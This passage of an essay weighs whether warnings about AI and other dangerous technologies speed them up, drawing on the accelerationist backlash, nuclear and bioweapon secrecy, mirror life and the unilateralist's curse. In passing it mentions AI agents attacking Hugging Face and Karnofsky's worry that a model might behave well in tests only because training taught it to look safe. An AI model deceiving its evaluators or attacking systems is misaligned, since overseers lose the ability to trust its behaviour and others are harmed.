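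But it is harder to say what moved them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month, and direct experience of powerful models may have frightened some employees more than any book had. Earlier warnings could still have helped by giving them an explanation of what they were seeing and a demand to make. Signing is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Coxon did. Employees who sign and then go back to training the next model still spend their working week advancing capabilities, even though their signatures support safety.

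### The backlash

As the safety movement became better known, people organised against it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, holds that faster technological progress is good and that attempts to slow it are dangerous. Its name parodies effective altruism, the charitable movement that many AI safety researchers came from. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published a manifesto with similar views that listed "existential risk" among the enemy's ideas.

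Its followers already thought AI was powerful and didn't need a warning to convince them, but safety campaigners gave them an opponent. It is hard to show that this brought any new money to AI, because people like Andreessen were investing in it anyway.

Spending by the political committees is easier to measure. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation. It started with more than $100 million, about as much as philanthropists give to AI safety in a year. The committee soon opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up committees of its own.

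Bores became a target because of his bill, which would hardly have existed without warnings about catastrophe, so here the warnings did provoke spending by the other side. But the industry would probably have spent heavily on elections anyway. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, the AI companies were copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent large sums on the 2024 elections without facing any warnings that cryptocurrency would end humanity. The AI industry is worth trillions of dollars and has many other interests before Congress, including permits, chips and copyright.

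The backlash hasn't clearly won either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival political group that supports regulation, so some of the money an AI company raised went to the safety side. This makes it harder to add up the money on each side, especially for people who think Anthropic should not exist.

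### Weighing the three claims

Alarm about AI has advanced capabilities. It helped to found OpenAI and to finance DeepMind and Anthropic, and Musk's worry led him to put his own money into a laboratory. The evidence for this effect is much weaker after 2022. By then investors could learn more about the power of AI from ChatGPT than from any campaigner, and the timing of investment follows product releases.

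Alarm about AI has probably brought more dollars to capabilities than to safety, but it has probably done more for safety in proportion to the field's size. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised so much money that even if the movement were responsible for only a small share of their existence, it would have brought more dollars to capabilities. But most of the industry would exist without the warnings, while most research on losing control of AI would not. If the warnings made the industry 5% larger and the safety field several times larger, they did far more for safety relative to its size.

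If safety work helps, the net effect of warnings depends on how much they expand the AI industry and the safety workforce in proportion to their sizes. In the reactor example, the risk depended on the number of builders divided by the number of safety workers. Suppose warnings made the AI industry 5% bigger, the top of the range Habryka and Christiano discussed for ChatGPT's effect on investment. Under that rule, the risk would stay the same if warnings also made the safety workforce 5% bigger, or about 50 people out of 1,100. Warnings have almost certainly added more safety workers than that.

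That rule favors people who warn, because it assumes that each safety worker reduces the danger and that nothing is lost if AGI arrives sooner. If safety research turns out to be little use against a superintelligence, warnings that sped up AI even slightly did more harm than good. Nobody can yet tell how useful the research will be, because the systems it is meant to control don't exist.

The answer probably depends on the period. In 2014 nearly everyone with money had dismissed general AI, so a warning could easily bring in new builders. By the middle of 2023 few such people were left to alert, while governments had no testing institutes and no laws on catastrophic risk. So the warnings since 2023 have probably reduced the danger a little, or at worst made no difference. The earlier warnings may have reduced or increased it, because they created most of the safety field but also helped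 create OpenAI, which released ChatGPT.

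## How can people warn without feeding the technology?

If a warning about AI could do more harm in 2014 than in 2023, people who warn about a technology have some control over how much they speed it up. They can choose their words, audience and timing, and they can involve others in the decision.

### What to say

Karnofsky advises against spreading two short messages about AI. One is that AI is powerful and may arrive soon, because many listeners respond by wanting to build it before somebody else does. The other is that AI is dangerous, without an explanation of how. This message also suggests that AI is powerful, so it carries much the same risk. It also leaves listeners with a poor understanding of the problem, so they may decide too quickly that the danger has passed and develop AI at full speed.

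Karnofsky would rather people explain how an AI could come to pursue goals of its own and harm whoever built it. An official who believes this has less reason to think his country will be safe if it builds such an AI first. Karnofsky also wants audiences to understand that an AI might behave well in tests only because training taught it to look safe. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. He prefers repeated conversations to viral posts, and hopes listeners will learn to defend the ideas in a detailed argument. That is a lot to ask of them, and one reader complained that Karnofsky's own article relied on five or ten others to explain its concepts.

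In the builder's calculation, his message raises L, her own loss in a disaster, perhaps enough to keep her from building. But the message works less well on a builder with a rival, because a disaster would kill her even if the rival caused it. To stop, she would also need some reason to think that the rival might stop too.

Nobody appears to have tested whether builders or officials respond as Karnofsky expects, and two well-documented cases are discouraging. Altman had encountered such explanations in *Superintelligence* before he proposed OpenAI, and Vance had encountered them in "AI 2027" before he answered a question about a pause by bringing up China. However, people who read such explanations and decided to stay away from AI would have left less evidence.

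The short messages look less risky with the general public than Karnofsky fears, since the survey experiments gave little sign that they make people more eager to build AI. He may still be right about national security officials, who worry him most, but he bases his advice on his own reasoning and on examples he has not described.

### Whom to tell

A private briefing reaches fewer people who might want to build the technology, but it usually goes to officials, executives and rich donors, who have the means to build it. Frisch, Peierls and the MAUD committee all wrote in confidence, and governments used their work to start building a bomb. The public also hears nothing, so it can't press anyone to be careful.

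Private disclosure works best when the person who finds a problem can tell someone who can fix it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether customers are asking for the genes of dangerous germs. In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) recommends that anyone who finds a way past these checks tell the makers of the screening tools, policymakers and biosecurity specialists, but not the public. He also advises against demanding a reward, testing the gap without permission, or making a dangerous organism to prove that the gap exists. The American cybersecurity agency may publish a software flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, but Millett doubts that such a deadline suits biology, where a gap may take much longer to close or may never close.

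His approach suits DNA synthesis because a few companies sell most of it. Someone worried about AI has nobody comparable to report to, because the companies best placed to prevent the harm are also building the technology and have already heard the warning.

Secrecy also makes a warning hard to check. In 2013, researchers reported a supposedly new botulinum toxin, type H. The journal agreed to leave out the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it, which was also a good reason to let more laboratories study it. The toxin turned out to resemble a hybrid of two known types, and an existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues think that even in the worst case it would have been a weapon of terror rather than a cause of global catastrophe, because earlier weapons programmes had found toxins hard to spread widely. They suggest that at least limited disclosure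 might have been better, and quote a commentary that calls it unethical to hold back competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial motives. Companies that withhold an AI model on safety grounds are also suspected of such motives. Testing of Mythos Preview by a British government institute helped Anthropic answer that suspicion.

Secrecy doesn't reliably avoid attention either. In May 2016 scientists held a closed meeting at Harvard Medical School about building a human genome from scratch. *What does it mean for researchers, journalists and the public* (Bessen, 2016) describes the sceptical coverage that followed, some of it illustrated with pictures from dystopian films. The organisers said they had kept reporters out because a journal was about to publish their proposal, but the coverage came before they could explain themselves.

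### Candour

Connor Leahy, who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, later thought that people worried about AI were keeping too much to themselves. In October 2023 he and Gabe published the essay "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". They wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but publicly supported milder measures because they considered a halt infeasible and feared they would lose influence by asking for one. Leahy and Gabe's main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They called hiding one's beliefs lying when it predictably misleads others.

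They also thought keeping quiet was bad strategy, because each person who does so makes it harder for the next to speak. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts want a halt, but each will say so only if at least 20 others already have. Then nobody speaks, and a minister who asks around concludes that nobody wants a halt. If 20 of them agree to speak on the same day, the other 40 will follow.

A reader replied that this isn't what people usually mean by lying, since someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 as long as he doesn't deny wanting $20. (*On lies and liars*, by one of the essay's writers, complains about a similar objection.) A participant in the discussion *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* once held views much like Leahy and Gabe's, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. This participant rejected the talk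 of lies and cowardice, but agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest.

The minimum wage example is a good answer to the accusation of lying, but the minister still can't tell how many experts want a halt.

Leahy and Gabe were attacking people who keep quiet to gain influence. Their argument hardly applies to someone who keeps quiet for fear that a warning will attract people to build the technology, since even a call to halt AGI implies that AGI is possible. But by October 2023 ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, so that fear was no longer much of a reason for silence.

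In 2026 many insiders did speak up at about the same time, including Amodei and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The voluntary accord and the talks with China followed. They are less than Leahy and Gabe wanted, but most of the insiders had asked for a slowdown rather than a halt.

### When to speak

An early warning reaches people before they have built careers and companies around a technology, while they can still easily give it up. But it also comes when few people have thought of the technology, so the attention it adds may do the most to speed the technology up. A late warning adds little attention, but it may come too late to change much.

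The dispute over H5N1 bird flu publicised the research but began too late to prevent it. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. H5N1 does not spread easily between people, but by 2018 it had killed more than half of the 860 people known to have caught it. The American government had paid for the research, but its biosecurity advisers objected to publication only after the scientists had done the experiments and submitted their papers.

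Researchers then paused this kind of work, the Dutch government tried to use export controls, and the World Health Organization held meetings. Both papers came out in 2012 anyway. By then, newspaper readers around the world had learned from the dispute that scientists knew how to make bird flu more contagious. As Lewis and colleagues point out, a public row like this shows wrongdoers which methods experts fear most, and may tempt scientists who want notoriety. Physicists had a similar problem in the 1940s, when Flerov noticed that they had stopped publishing.

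There was a good argument for publishing. Wild strains already had the mutations, though no single strain had all of them, and people who monitor bird flu need to know which to look for. Although publishing the mutations helps a terrorist, keeping them secret makes the natural virus harder to track, so Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors" in this case.

They propose three principles for handling dangerous biological information:

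- Predict which work is likely to produce it, before the work begins.
- Consider how much it would help people who mean well and people who mean harm.
- Disclose it in the way that puts likely wrongdoers at the greatest disadvantage.

Under the first principle, people would have argued about the H5N1 research when the scientists applied for funding. For the second, Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece matters less if many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to give away. They judge that the mousepox result was a much larger piece than the toxin's sequence, and that the worst case, a smallpox virus that defeats the vaccine, could threaten civilisation. Publishing the mousepox result therefore needed a stronger justification. Under the third principle, scientists might check who gets access to a result, or publish it without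 pointing out how somebody could misuse it.

These principles fit a laboratory result better than a warning about a whole technology. The third also depends on defenders and wrongdoers being mostly different people. An AI company may be both, if it tries to make its models safe while racing to make them more powerful.

### Mirror life

Biologists have recently warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. Many molecules in living things, including DNA and the amino acids in proteins, can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop mirror bacteria in people, animals or plants.

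Some scientists wanted to build mirror cells. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $3 million to a project to design, construct and "safely deploy" them. The same year, Open Philanthropy began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, and a long technical report came out with it.

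The report on mirror bacteria explains why its authors published it. They accepted that they would inevitably draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and they did not think that drawing attention was always the best way to deal with a threat. They published anyway because scientists had long hoped to create mirror life, and well-meaning research would probably produce it eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. Readers copied this explanation beneath the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*.

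Their reasoning makes sense because the most likely builders already thought that mirror cells might be feasible but had overlooked the danger, and a warning is especially likely to put such people off. For example, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, but Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they changed their minds and helped write the warning, as did recipients of the 2019 grant. Adamala gave up her work towards a mirror cell. But they changed their minds while studying the risk with colleagues, before the public heard about it, so this is better evidence for private persuasion than for a public campaign.

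Publication did let outsiders look for mistakes, which had been difficult with toxin H. One of the authors said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that an error would have been great news for the world, but nobody had found one. Some scientists disagree with the conclusions. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly and probably not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms were far beyond present-day science. He thinks it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that might have medical benefits.

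By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had called for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. According to ECOticias, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. Scientists and officials met in Paris and Manchester, and the National Academies held a workshop whose proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), begin with the warning. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes research that may make mirror life detectable.

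Governments have done less, and none appears to have passed a law against creating mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The article also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, and introducing regulation later.

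The technical obstacles to building a mirror cell are shrinking. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that they still made one impossible, but it also cited the United Nations' scientific advisory board, which found that researchers had already built several of the necessary parts, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. The board expected further progress to make mirror life cheaper and bring it within reach of more people.

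There is no public sign that the warning has inspired anyone to build a mirror bacterium. But only two years have passed, and a secret weapons programme would not appear in journals. The scientists who gave the warning also had an easier task than people who warn about AI. Only a few laboratories wanted to make mirror cells, no trillion-dollar business was at stake, and chemists can make medicines from mirror molecules without a living mirror organism.

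### Who decides?

When several people know a dangerous fact, any one of them can reveal it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many disclosures even if everyone wants what is best for the world. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about disclosure, and that person is likely to be mistaken.

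Suppose several laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value with its own random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory would mistakenly publish about 16% of the time. With N laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.841^N.

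| Laboratories that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With ten laboratories, most will usually favour silence, but one optimist is enough to overrule them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would become less willing to act alone. The laboratories could vote. With five laboratories, a majority would wrongly publish only 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acted on its own. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate before publishing. In one of the paper's examples, the best threshold for four laboratories is 1 instead of 0. This cuts the chance of a harmful publication in the table from 50% to 9%. It also slightly reduces the chance that somebody publishes when publication would do good, from almost 100% to 94% for a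 true value of +1.

In the late 1970s staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although the four governments thought to know the secret had all kept it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy fed the Cold War, and Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. They also cite Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left the Manhattan Project. Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project. That probably gives him too much credit, since Frisch and Peierls alerted the government separately. But the case still supports the general point, because several physicists had the same idea and only one of them needed to speak.

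Critics of the principle think the world needs more people who act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists some who did, including Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that society already punishes dissent enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede that historical examples may count against the principle. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. The model also assumes that the laboratories make independent errors. If they all share a bias, perhaps because their researchers trained together or because they would all profit from publishing, a vote won't correct it.

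The curse applies more to a new and dangerous finding than to a general warning about AI. Thousands of people could give such a warning, and many have, so one person's silence would do little to keep others from hearing it. Someone more careful than most of the others may do more good by speaking.

Voting also raises the question of who gets a vote. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most of the people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but the public might have voted in favor. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders. Someone deciding alone can imagine how outsiders would vote, but outsiders can't actually vote until somebody tells them the secret. The people who warned about mirror life could consult dozens of scientists, including some who had wanted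 to build mirror cells, but asking the public whether to publish the warning would have meant giving it.
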